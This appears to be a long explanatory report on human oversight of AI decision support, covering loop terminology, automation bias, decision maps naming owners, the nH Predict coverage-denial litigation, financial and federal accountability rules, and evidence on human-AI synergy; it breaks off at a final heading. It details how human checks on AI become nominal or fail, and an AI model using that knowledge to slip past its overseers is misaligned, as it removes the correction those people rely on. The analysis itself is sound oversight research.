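# Keeping a person responsible for decisions made with AI advice: disclosing sources, verifying them and assigning accountability

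## What it means to keep a person responsible for AI advice

An AI decision support system gives a person an estimate, a ranking, a recommendation or a written brief, and the person then decides. For example, a doctor reads a risk score before choosing a treatment, a loan officer sees a suggested answer beside an application, or a minister's office receives a summary that a language model drafted. Because a person makes the decision, others can ask that person for reasons. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without anyone having to choose, as when a system refuses a loan.

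The person responsible for a decision may contribute very little to it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that a recommendation results from many automated steps, such as selecting which data count and drawing inferences from them. If someone accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, which in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding on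 its own and to design their oversight accordingly.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe a person's relation to such a system. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve or change each AI output before it takes effect. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) give the example of software that screens patients for a clinical trial while a researcher reviews its selections against each patient's health, history and other medicines. If no patient can enrol without that review, the researcher is in the loop.

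A human is *on the loop* when the system's output takes effect unless the person monitoring it intervenes. In card fraud detection, software often passes or blocks each payment as it arrives, and an analyst steps in when a pattern looks wrong. Humans are *in command* when they set the aims and limits of the system's use, including whether to use it at all. School governors who let software draft the timetable but not grade essays are in command, even if they never see an output.

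All three terms appear in a footnote to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which adds that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Usage since then has been loose. Baum and Laux (2026) complain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that people apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, as a gate, if no output is issued, and on the loop, as a switch, if the output goes ahead anyway. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, while a two-hour window for a veto is a switch.

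Some published examples change category under this test. Kandikatla and Radeljić classify a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions as "human in command", but under this test the researcher is a gate. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article, opens with Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible when a lending model approves or declines an application. She questions the model and corrects its mistakes, but whether she is in or on the loop depends on whether a loan can go out without her.

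An executive, meaning the person with authority to commit the organisation to a decision, is always in the loop when acting on a written brief, because a brief cannot close a factory or sign a contract. Her being in the loop does not show whether her decision is a good one. Baum and Laux treat a person's place in the loop separately from whether she forms her judgement independently of the system or through it. An executive who knows a subject only from the brief can approve or reject the decision, but everything she knows about the subject came from the system.

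### Why keep a person responsible at all

The usual reason for keeping a person responsible is that people catch errors. The World Economic Forum article reports a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool, meaning they made a decision that departed from its output, in about 2% of cases. When they disagreed with the tool, the radiologists were right nearly nine times in ten, and the tool alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. This is decent evidence that people catch errors in that task, but the accuracy figure covers only disagreements, so it excludes scans that both the tool and the radiologist misread. On other tasks, human review has made results worse.

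People also have a claim to another person's attention when a decision affects their lives. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that medicine and criminal justice involve questions of ethics and dignity that algorithms may not fully capture. European data protection law gives this claim some support by allowing people subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. This reason for keeping a person responsible would apply even if the system were perfectly accurate, since a tenant facing eviction may want a hearing even if the score is right. It matters much less when a company is choosing between two paper suppliers.

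Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Nobody can dismiss a language model or vote it out of office, but an organisation may keep a person in place mainly to take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research on how clinicians and even patients become scapegoats for failures of an opaque system, a role called the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EDPS compares this with the label "pilot error", which can hide bad training, procedures and cockpit design. Verfassungsblog (2025) questions whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. It seems fair to hold a person answerable only if they had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise.

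Human review can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A second radiologist who never meets the patient may catch errors without helping the patient feel heard. At an appeal, a caseworker may listen carefully but be unable to tell whether the model was wrong. An organisation that adds human review to a process should be able to say which purpose the review is meant to serve.

### Disclosure, verification and a name

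Keeping a person responsible for a decision made with AI advice requires three things. *Source disclosure* means telling the decision-maker which data, documents and assumptions the advice rests on. *Source verification* means checking that a cited source exists, says what the advice claims and is reliable. *Named accountability* means that an identified person, the decision owner, answers for each decision point. A decision point is any step where a choice by a person or a system can change the outcome.

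Suppose a town council receives an AI-written brief on flood defences with sixty linked references. The sources are fully disclosed, but each councillor assumes that a colleague or an official has followed the links. Nobody has, and one of them leads to a report about a different river. The long list may even do some harm, because it suggests that someone has checked the sources.

A person can be named as responsible for a decision without having the sources behind the advice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers supervised the algorithm and had formal authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, the system presented its results in ways that made them hard to assess for an individual case, workloads were excessive, and some local managers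 discouraged or prohibited overrides. A job seeker could complain to a named adviser, but the adviser would have had few reasons to give beyond the category itself.

Verification also fails, though less visibly, when nobody is named to act on the results. For example, an analyst checks the references in a merger brief, finds two that do not support the price forecast, and emails this finding to a working group of nine. No member is responsible for acting on the email, so the forecast reaches the board unchanged. Without disclosure, readers can do little verification because they cannot see the sources. They can judge only whether a claim sounds right, and fluent text usually sounds right.

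Official guidance covers these demands unevenly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions to assess themselves, includes documented roles and escalation procedures, decision logs, and evidence that every decision is traceable to its grounds. This largely covers disclosure and named accountability, but the checklist doesn't include opening a cited document and comparing it with the claim. That omission is understandable for a system that scores people from their records, but it is a gap for a written brief, because a citation can be false even when all the paperwork around it is in order.

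### One large decision or many similar ones

To meet the demands, an organisation needs different procedures for a single consequential decision, such as closing a factory, and for a stream of similar cases, such as several hundred benefit claims a week.

When cases arrive in a stream, the reviewer (a person who checks AI outputs before or after they take effect) has little time for each one, but the organisation can measure how often reviewers override the system and how often they turn out to be right. It can also place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport screening does something similar when software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage. Where nobody can review every case, the EDPS describes sampling, and its checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example. Sampling finds mistakes after they have taken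 effect, and it doesn't protect people whose files aren't selected. The EDPS therefore recommends looking harder at cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

A single decision provides no series of results to count, its outcome may take years to appear, and nobody will learn how the alternative would have gone. The effort therefore has to go into making the decision, with time to open the sources that matter and a second person to look at them. The EDPS calls this second look the four-eyes principle and distinguishes two forms. One person can review the other's conclusion, which allows reflection, or both can judge separately without knowing each other's view, which keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Anyone who later wants to know whether the executive decided well will depend on the decision record, the stored account of what she saw, checked and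 decided, and why.

Some decisions belong to both kinds. A bank that adopts a lending model makes one large choice, which then leads to many small ones. Care in the small decisions cannot make up for a poor choice of model. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

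Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. With a written brief, the second error is probably harder to avoid, because readers can check the claims it makes but have nothing to alert them to what it omits. Experiments have found the bias in both experts and novices.

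The underlying worry is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about process plants, describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", including taking over when something goes wrong.

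Taking over manual control needs more skill than running the plant normally, because by then it is already behaving strangely. But manual skill and the knowledge needed for diagnosis both fade without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Monitoring is no easier. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The arrangement is also illogical, because the company installed the computer to make these decisions better than the operator does, and then asks him to check them. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he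 can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inferior. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also warned about computer advice, since someone who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in thinking the problem through. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

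Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues revisited the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), using case studies from three domains to see where the ironies persisted. In 2025, the EDPS quoted the "impossible task" passage in its account of why overseers fail.

Only some of these problems carry over to an executive reading a brief from an AI system. The limits on vigilance apply to control rooms and streams of cases, whereas an executive usually has days, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The loss of practice carries over, since a finance director who has read AI forecasts for five years and built none is in much the same position as an operator who has stopped working the controls by hand. The impossible task carries over only in part, because much of a brief consists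 of claims about documents and figures that exist independently of the system. A reader who could never have written the brief can still open a lease and read the date on it, but judging the conclusion drawn from those facts remains hard.

### The clinic brief

In an invented example, the chief executive of a hospital group must decide whether to close one of its five clinics. A member of her planning staff has an AI system write a brief. The brief recommends closure and makes 40 factual claims, including the number of patients the clinic saw last year, the date its lease ends, the bus journey to the nearest alternative, and how clinic closures by other hospital groups affected missed appointments.

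She is the executive here and answers to the group's board. She is in the loop, since the clinic stays open until she acts. This is a single decision, and it would be hard to reverse once staff have left and the lease has gone. Some claims matter more than others. A mistake about the bus journey might change the answer, but a mistake about the year the clinic opened would not. At ten minutes each, checking all 40 claims would take one person a little under seven hours. When the brief reaches her desk, nobody has opened any of the documents behind it.

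## Mapping the decision and naming who answers for each step

By the time the clinic brief reaches the chief executive, several people have already shaped her decision. Someone asked whether to close the clinic and left out the option of shorter hours. Someone else picked the records the AI system could read. A decision map lists these earlier choices alongside the final one and names the person responsible for each.

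### Drawing the map

A decision based on AI advice usually goes through six steps: framing the question, choosing the data and the tool, producing the advice, summarising it for the executive, deciding, and acting. The decision points are the stages where someone could have changed the result by acting differently, and they are easier to find by working backwards from the action. For example, someone who cuts a brief from thirty pages to two is at a decision point, unlike someone who forwards it unread.

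For each point, the map records who owns it, what the owner receives and may change, and what triggers escalation to someone with more authority. The owner is always a person, never a department or a piece of software. Triggers should leave little room for argument. "No document supports this claim" is a better trigger than "serious concerns", because people with a deadline tend to play down their concerns.

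The hospital group's map might look like this:

| Step | Owner | Receives | May change | Escalates when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Chief executive | The board's savings target and the accounts of all five clinics | The question and the list of options | Every option would cut a service the board has promised to keep (to the board) |
| Choosing data and tool | Head of planning | The question, a list of available records, the AI systems the group allows | Which records and which system to use, or whether to use AI at all | Patient numbers for any month are missing (to the chief executive) |
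| Producing the advice | Planning analyst | The AI brief and the documents it cites | Any claim in the brief, including striking it out | No document supports a claim that could change the answer (to the head of planning) |
| Summarising | Chief of staff | The full brief and the analyst's notes | Length, order and wording, but no figure or caveat | The analyst disagrees with the summary (to the chief executive) |
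| Deciding | Chief executive | The summary, the full brief, the analyst's notes, the clinic manager's view | Approve, reject, postpone or ask for another option | Evidence on a decisive claim still conflicts (to the board) |
| Acting | Director of operations | The signed decision and its conditions | Dates and the order of steps | A fact behind the decision changes, such as a new offer from the landlord (to the chief executive) |

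The chief executive will remember that she is responsible for the decision, but she may forget that she is also responsible for choosing the question. A brief that answers "should we close this clinic?" need not include an estimate of what opening four days a week would save.

The summary is just as easy to overlook. Suppose the brief reports that missed appointments rose 2% to 15% after closures elsewhere, and the summary mentions "a modest rise". The chief of staff has decided how much of the risk the chief executive will see. He is responsible for the summary even if he had an AI system write it.

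The last row needs more care if software also carries out the decision. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that a model only propose actions and that something outside the model authorise them. Low-risk actions can go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones must be verified through a separate channel. At the clinic, software might cancel a stationery order by itself, but the director would confirm any change to patients' appointments, and a second person would read the lease before anyone gave notice on it. The paper is a perspective piece and does not test this grading, but it seems reasonable to check actions more strictly when they can do more damage.

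A map drawn from the organisation chart will probably show who has authority but not how they use it, so it is worth asking the people in each row what happened the last time they disagreed with the system.

### What an owner needs

A named owner may lack the means to do the job, as Poland's employment advisers did. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and set out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to do it reliably. These conditions are meant for overseers, but they also fit the owner of any decision point.

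*Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone on a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the system's ranking and report the problem. A job fails this condition when it offers what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that colleagues ignore by default. The clinic's director of operations would lack causal power if she could formally postpone the closure but the lawyers had already given notice on the lease.

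*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. The chief of staff would lack it if he had to summarise the brief without seeing the analyst's notes. Even an expert reviewer would lack it with only a few seconds per case.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and then carry it through. Working conditions can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, who faces the same limits on vigilance as Bainbridge's plant operators. Exhaustion has a similar effect, so an analyst checking her fortieth claim at the end of a twelve-hour day may be too tired to check it properly.

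*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common failure than bad faith. In the paper's example, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system's ranking. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people whose applications look weaker. A director of operations whose bonus depends on the savings from closing the clinic has the same problem.

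On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Competence helps a person meet these conditions, so it is not listed separately. The EU's AI Act, however, requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

Read literally, the definition excuses a reviewer who never opened the file, because he lacked knowledge of the case. That seems wrong, and a decision map should count as knowledge whatever an owner could have found out with reasonable effort.

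Accountability can work against good oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that people who feel answerable may pay closer attention, but that someone who must file a report after every override of the AI may stop overriding it. An escalation rule should therefore not make disagreeing with the AI much more work than agreeing with it.

### The nH Predict case

The tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the United States' public health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, pieced together how the company used the tool from internal documents, court filings and interviews with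 mostly anonymous former employees.

The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, and produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date. A naviHealth case manager collects the medical records, runs the tool and decides whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician, called a medical reviewer or medical director, formally makes the final decision.

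The tool's estimate can still become the final decision. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the tool estimated 16.6 days of care for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

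According to STAT's documents, naviHealth tied staff targets to the estimate after the purchase. In 2022 case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The company calculated this across all of a manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If each of the 27 had an estimate of 17 days, the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days in total, so a single patient who needed another week would exceed the target unless others left early.

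Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing paperwork deadlines and failing to meet performance goals, including this one. A training document told case managers that if a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave, they should explain that the projection came from comparisons with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

Former employees also doubted that the physicians formed their own view. In 2021 case managers complained that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case.

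UnitedHealth has consistently said that medical directors, applying Medicare's criteria, make the decisions to refuse cover, "not a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". NaviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending care and a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

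The company's answer and the former employees' account could both be true, because a physician may sign every refusal even if the estimate settles most of them in advance. If the reporting is right, case managers knew the patients but could not approve more days, and their targets gave them a reason not to ask. Their caseloads were also too large for them to take in every file. Physicians could approve more days, but at least one of them may not have used the information he had. A map that lists only the case manager and the physician would omit whoever set the 1% target, which may have affected more stays than any single physician did.

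HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces the widely repeated "90% error rate" to a lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure does not measure how often the tool is wrong.

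That lawsuit began in November 2023 in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose coverage stopped after about 19 days and whose family then paid for nearly a year of care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the contract and depend on who made the claim decisions. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them, and the plaintiffs say software did.

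The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over, among other things, documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also provide documents on how care coordinators and medical directors are paid, evaluated and disciplined, and on its internal AI Review Board, including the members' names. It may withhold the source code and underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's rate of denying post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show whether the tool or other changes in how the company handled claims caused the increase. The court has yet to decide whether nH Predict makes coverage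 decisions.

It had not answered that question by early September 2026. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group calls the central allegation false and says that no fact witness had yet given a deposition and that the parties had not yet argued whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected patients. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. NaviHealth is now called Home & Community Care, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

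### One owner or several

UnitedHealth told the court that identifying every medical director and care coordinator involved in ending patients' cover would mean listing thousands of current and former employees. The number is that large mostly because there were so many cases. The company says a physician made each refusal, so someone could have answered for each one, but having a physician's name at the last step did not settle who had really decided.

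Having a single owner still has advantages. A patient or a board member knows whom to ask, and the owner cannot assume that a colleague has read the file. An owner who knows in advance that she will have to explain a decision can also insist on seeing the evidence before it is made. But one person seldom has both the knowledge and the power needed, and she may be blamed for choices that other people made before the matter reached her.

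Sharing responsibility matches the work more closely, because the analyst can answer for the patient numbers and the chief executive for what she did with them. Under the definition in Sterz and colleagues, an overseer and the organisation using the system are both responsible for a risk if both have power, knowledge and self-control with respect to it. But shared responsibility tends to leave gaps, as it did when the town councillors left sixty references unopened.

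One workable arrangement assigns one owner to each decision point and makes one of these owners responsible for the map of the whole decision. That person, the chief executive in the clinic's case, has to notice when a step has no owner or when one owner's targets undermine another's judgement. An organisation that handles a stream of cases also needs someone to answer for the system across all of them, because no individual reviewer can see, for example, that refusals have doubled.

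### Finance in the UK and federal agencies in the US

British financial regulation makes named people answer for specific responsibilities. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, introduced in response, began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, and each has a statement of responsibilities setting out what he or she answers for. Banks and other larger firms also keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

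If a firm breaks the rules, a regulator can penalise the senior manager for that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect. The test resembles the four conditions in that it depends on what someone in that position could have done.

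In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new IT system in 2018. The regulator found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but it resembles one in which an executive relies on written advice, and a model could plausibly write that advice.

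The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority considers that existing senior managers answer for AI in their own areas. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators consulted on making the regime less burdensome, including by requiring advance approval for fewer roles. A firm copying the model should therefore take its forms from the current rulebooks.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, classifies a federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The rules for high-impact uses can apply even if a human oversees the decision. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review and a formal acceptance of the risk. It must also train the people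 who operate the system, provide for human intervention and monitor the results. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, but must give written reasons and report the waiver.

The memorandum makes it fairly clear who can approve an exception, but it sets no personal penalty for that person like those in British finance. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that agencies need to decide, before deployment, who can suspend a system and who accepts responsibility when it fails. His opinion piece offers no evidence that agencies with such officials do better, but the power to suspend is a useful addition to any map of a decision. In the hospital group, somebody should be able to tell the planning staff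 to stop using the AI system altogether, but the table above gives no one that power once the head of planning has chosen the tool.

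## Deciding where human review is worth having

A decision map can assign a reviewer more work than anyone could do in the time available. Suppose the hospital group also uses an AI system to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. Four hundred letters arrive each day, and one nurse approves the system's answers before the booking office acts on them. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each letter. A proper check means opening the patient's record and comparing it with the letter. If that takes ten minutes, she can check 48 letters a day, or 12%. Checking all 400 would take nearly 67 hours a day, so it would need nine nurses.

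The group could still require her approval on every letter. She would then check some properly and approve the rest with little or no checking, and nobody would have decided which ones to check. The group has at least five options and can choose among them deliberately.

### Five options

Reviewing every output is worthwhile when a single mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and there are enough reviewers. It also gives everyone affected some human attention. If the outputs are medical letters, for example, a glance at each one may catch gross errors, such as a letter filed under the wrong patient, but it is not enough to check the medical judgement.

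Reviewing a random sample catches few mistakes but shows how common they are. If the system sorts 5% of letters wrongly, it makes 20 mistakes a day, and a random 48 letters will contain two or three of them. Even if the nurse catches every mistake in her sample, the other 17 or 18 go through. Over a five-day week, she will check 240 letters and find about 12 mistakes, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 3% and 9%. Sampling suits work where mistakes are easy to correct and the main question is whether the system is good enough to keep.

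Reviewing only the cases where the system is uncertain should catch more mistakes per hour. If half of the 20 mistakes were among the 48 letters the system was least certain about, the nurse could catch ten a day. But this works only if the system tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, and the cut-off is hard to set. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Across eight set-ups with different instructions and output formats, accuracy against human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yet a rule that flagged every answer scoring below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of answers to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0% under another. At those rates, the nurse would review either four letters a day or 164, and reviewing 164 would take her more than 27 hours.

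The score in that test was the probability the model gave to a topic code at one point in its output. It was not calibrated, so a score of 0.99 did not mean the answer was right 99% of the time. A calibrated score might work better, but mistakes with high scores would still not reach the reviewer. On 191 questions, about 16% of the total, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Sending a case to a person only when the set-ups disagreed would have missed all of these, though some may be borderline questions or mistakes by the coders.

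The nurse could therefore spend three-quarters of her time on uncertain letters and the rest on a random sample of the others, about 12 a day. The choice of letters should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A letter wrongly marked "routine" may delay a cancer diagnosis by weeks, whereas one wrongly marked "urgent" wastes an early appointment. She should therefore also see letters marked "routine" that mention bleeding or weight loss, even when the system's confidence is high.

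Letting the person decide unaided suits cases that they handle better than the system, or that differ from anything the system has been tested on. For example, the nurse might sort all letters about children herself, without seeing the system's answer, because it could influence hers. She stays in practice, unlike Bainbridge's operators, and the group gets an independent judgement to compare with the system's, but sorting these letters takes as long as it did before.

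Not using the AI is the right choice if mistakes are serious and nobody can check for them properly. It may also make sense when checking the AI's answers takes as long as doing the work. If a person can sort a letter from scratch in ten minutes, a system whose every answer needs a ten-minute check saves no time.

### What the review is meant to achieve

The choice also depends on how much the group expects of its reviewer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework from a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge it by how much it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the one before.

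*Handover* means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The nurse does this if she sorts letters by hand when the computer fails. She needs to know the state of the queue and to have kept up her skills, but she doesn't have to spot a subtle mistake.

*Error detection* means noticing that the output of a working system is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. The nurse can do this only if she has information that shows the mistake. If the family doctor left a symptom out of both the letter and the record, the nurse cannot find it in 72 seconds or in ten minutes.

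*Synergy* means that the person corrects enough wrong outputs, and leaves enough right ones unchanged, for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. The reviewer's own mistakes therefore also count. A nurse who corrects ten wrong answers a day but spoils twelve right ones has detected errors but made the results worse overall.

A reviewer may still serve another purpose even if she and the AI system together never outperform the better of the two working alone. But if the hospital says she makes the results more accurate, they have to be more accurate with her review than when the system works alone.

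Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it does harm. In the *systemic* layer, people look at results across many patients. A clinical safety officer might notice a pattern of false alarms, and a committee might then limit the tool to certain groups of patients. In the *compliance* layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require the developer to retrain the model.

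Only the real-time layer can protect the patient whose scan is on the screen, but a radiologist reading one scan at a time can't easily notice that the tool has slowly become less accurate. Random sampling mostly serves the systemic layer. The layers also have to be connected. If the nurse corrects the same kind of mistake every Monday but has no way to report it, she will have to keep correcting it.

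The framework includes a template for recording who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. That is useful, but the exercise was done on paper and did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

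### When a person and an AI do better together

Researchers have measured synergy more directly than the other aims. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and some tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The review expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

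People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On accuracy alone, an average organisation in these experiments would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

Tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few of these to be sure the gain was real. Sorting letters is a choice between fixed options. A written brief involves both kinds of task, because drafting it is creative work and approving or rejecting its recommendation is a choice.

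Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least able to correct the system on tasks where it outperforms them.

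These experiments mostly tested systems older than today's. *Confirmation bias (2025)*, a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the review found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The review team has since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, which AI agents update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As in the earlier review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

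The newer review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance. For referral letters, the system might stop judging urgency and only extract the symptoms and dates, leaving the nurse to judge the urgency.

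*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases in which participants never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback. People working with the AI tended to do better than either alone when they received both explanations from it and feedback on outcomes, by an estimated 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse, by 0.31. No experiment varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so this too is only a correlation. It does suggest telling the nurse, a few weeks later, which of her patients turned out to be seriously ill, but the chief executive deciding about the clinic will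 get no such feedback.

Many medical studies don't show whether human reviewers improve on the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians found 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it, though it describes the overall gain in accuracy as not statistically significant. Those figures can help a hospital decide whether to give clinicians the AI, but they don't show whether the AI would do as well without the clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of these also reported how the AI performed alone. A hospital can fill this gap itself by testing the nurse alone, the system alone and the two together on a few hundred old letters for which it knows the right answers.

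### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

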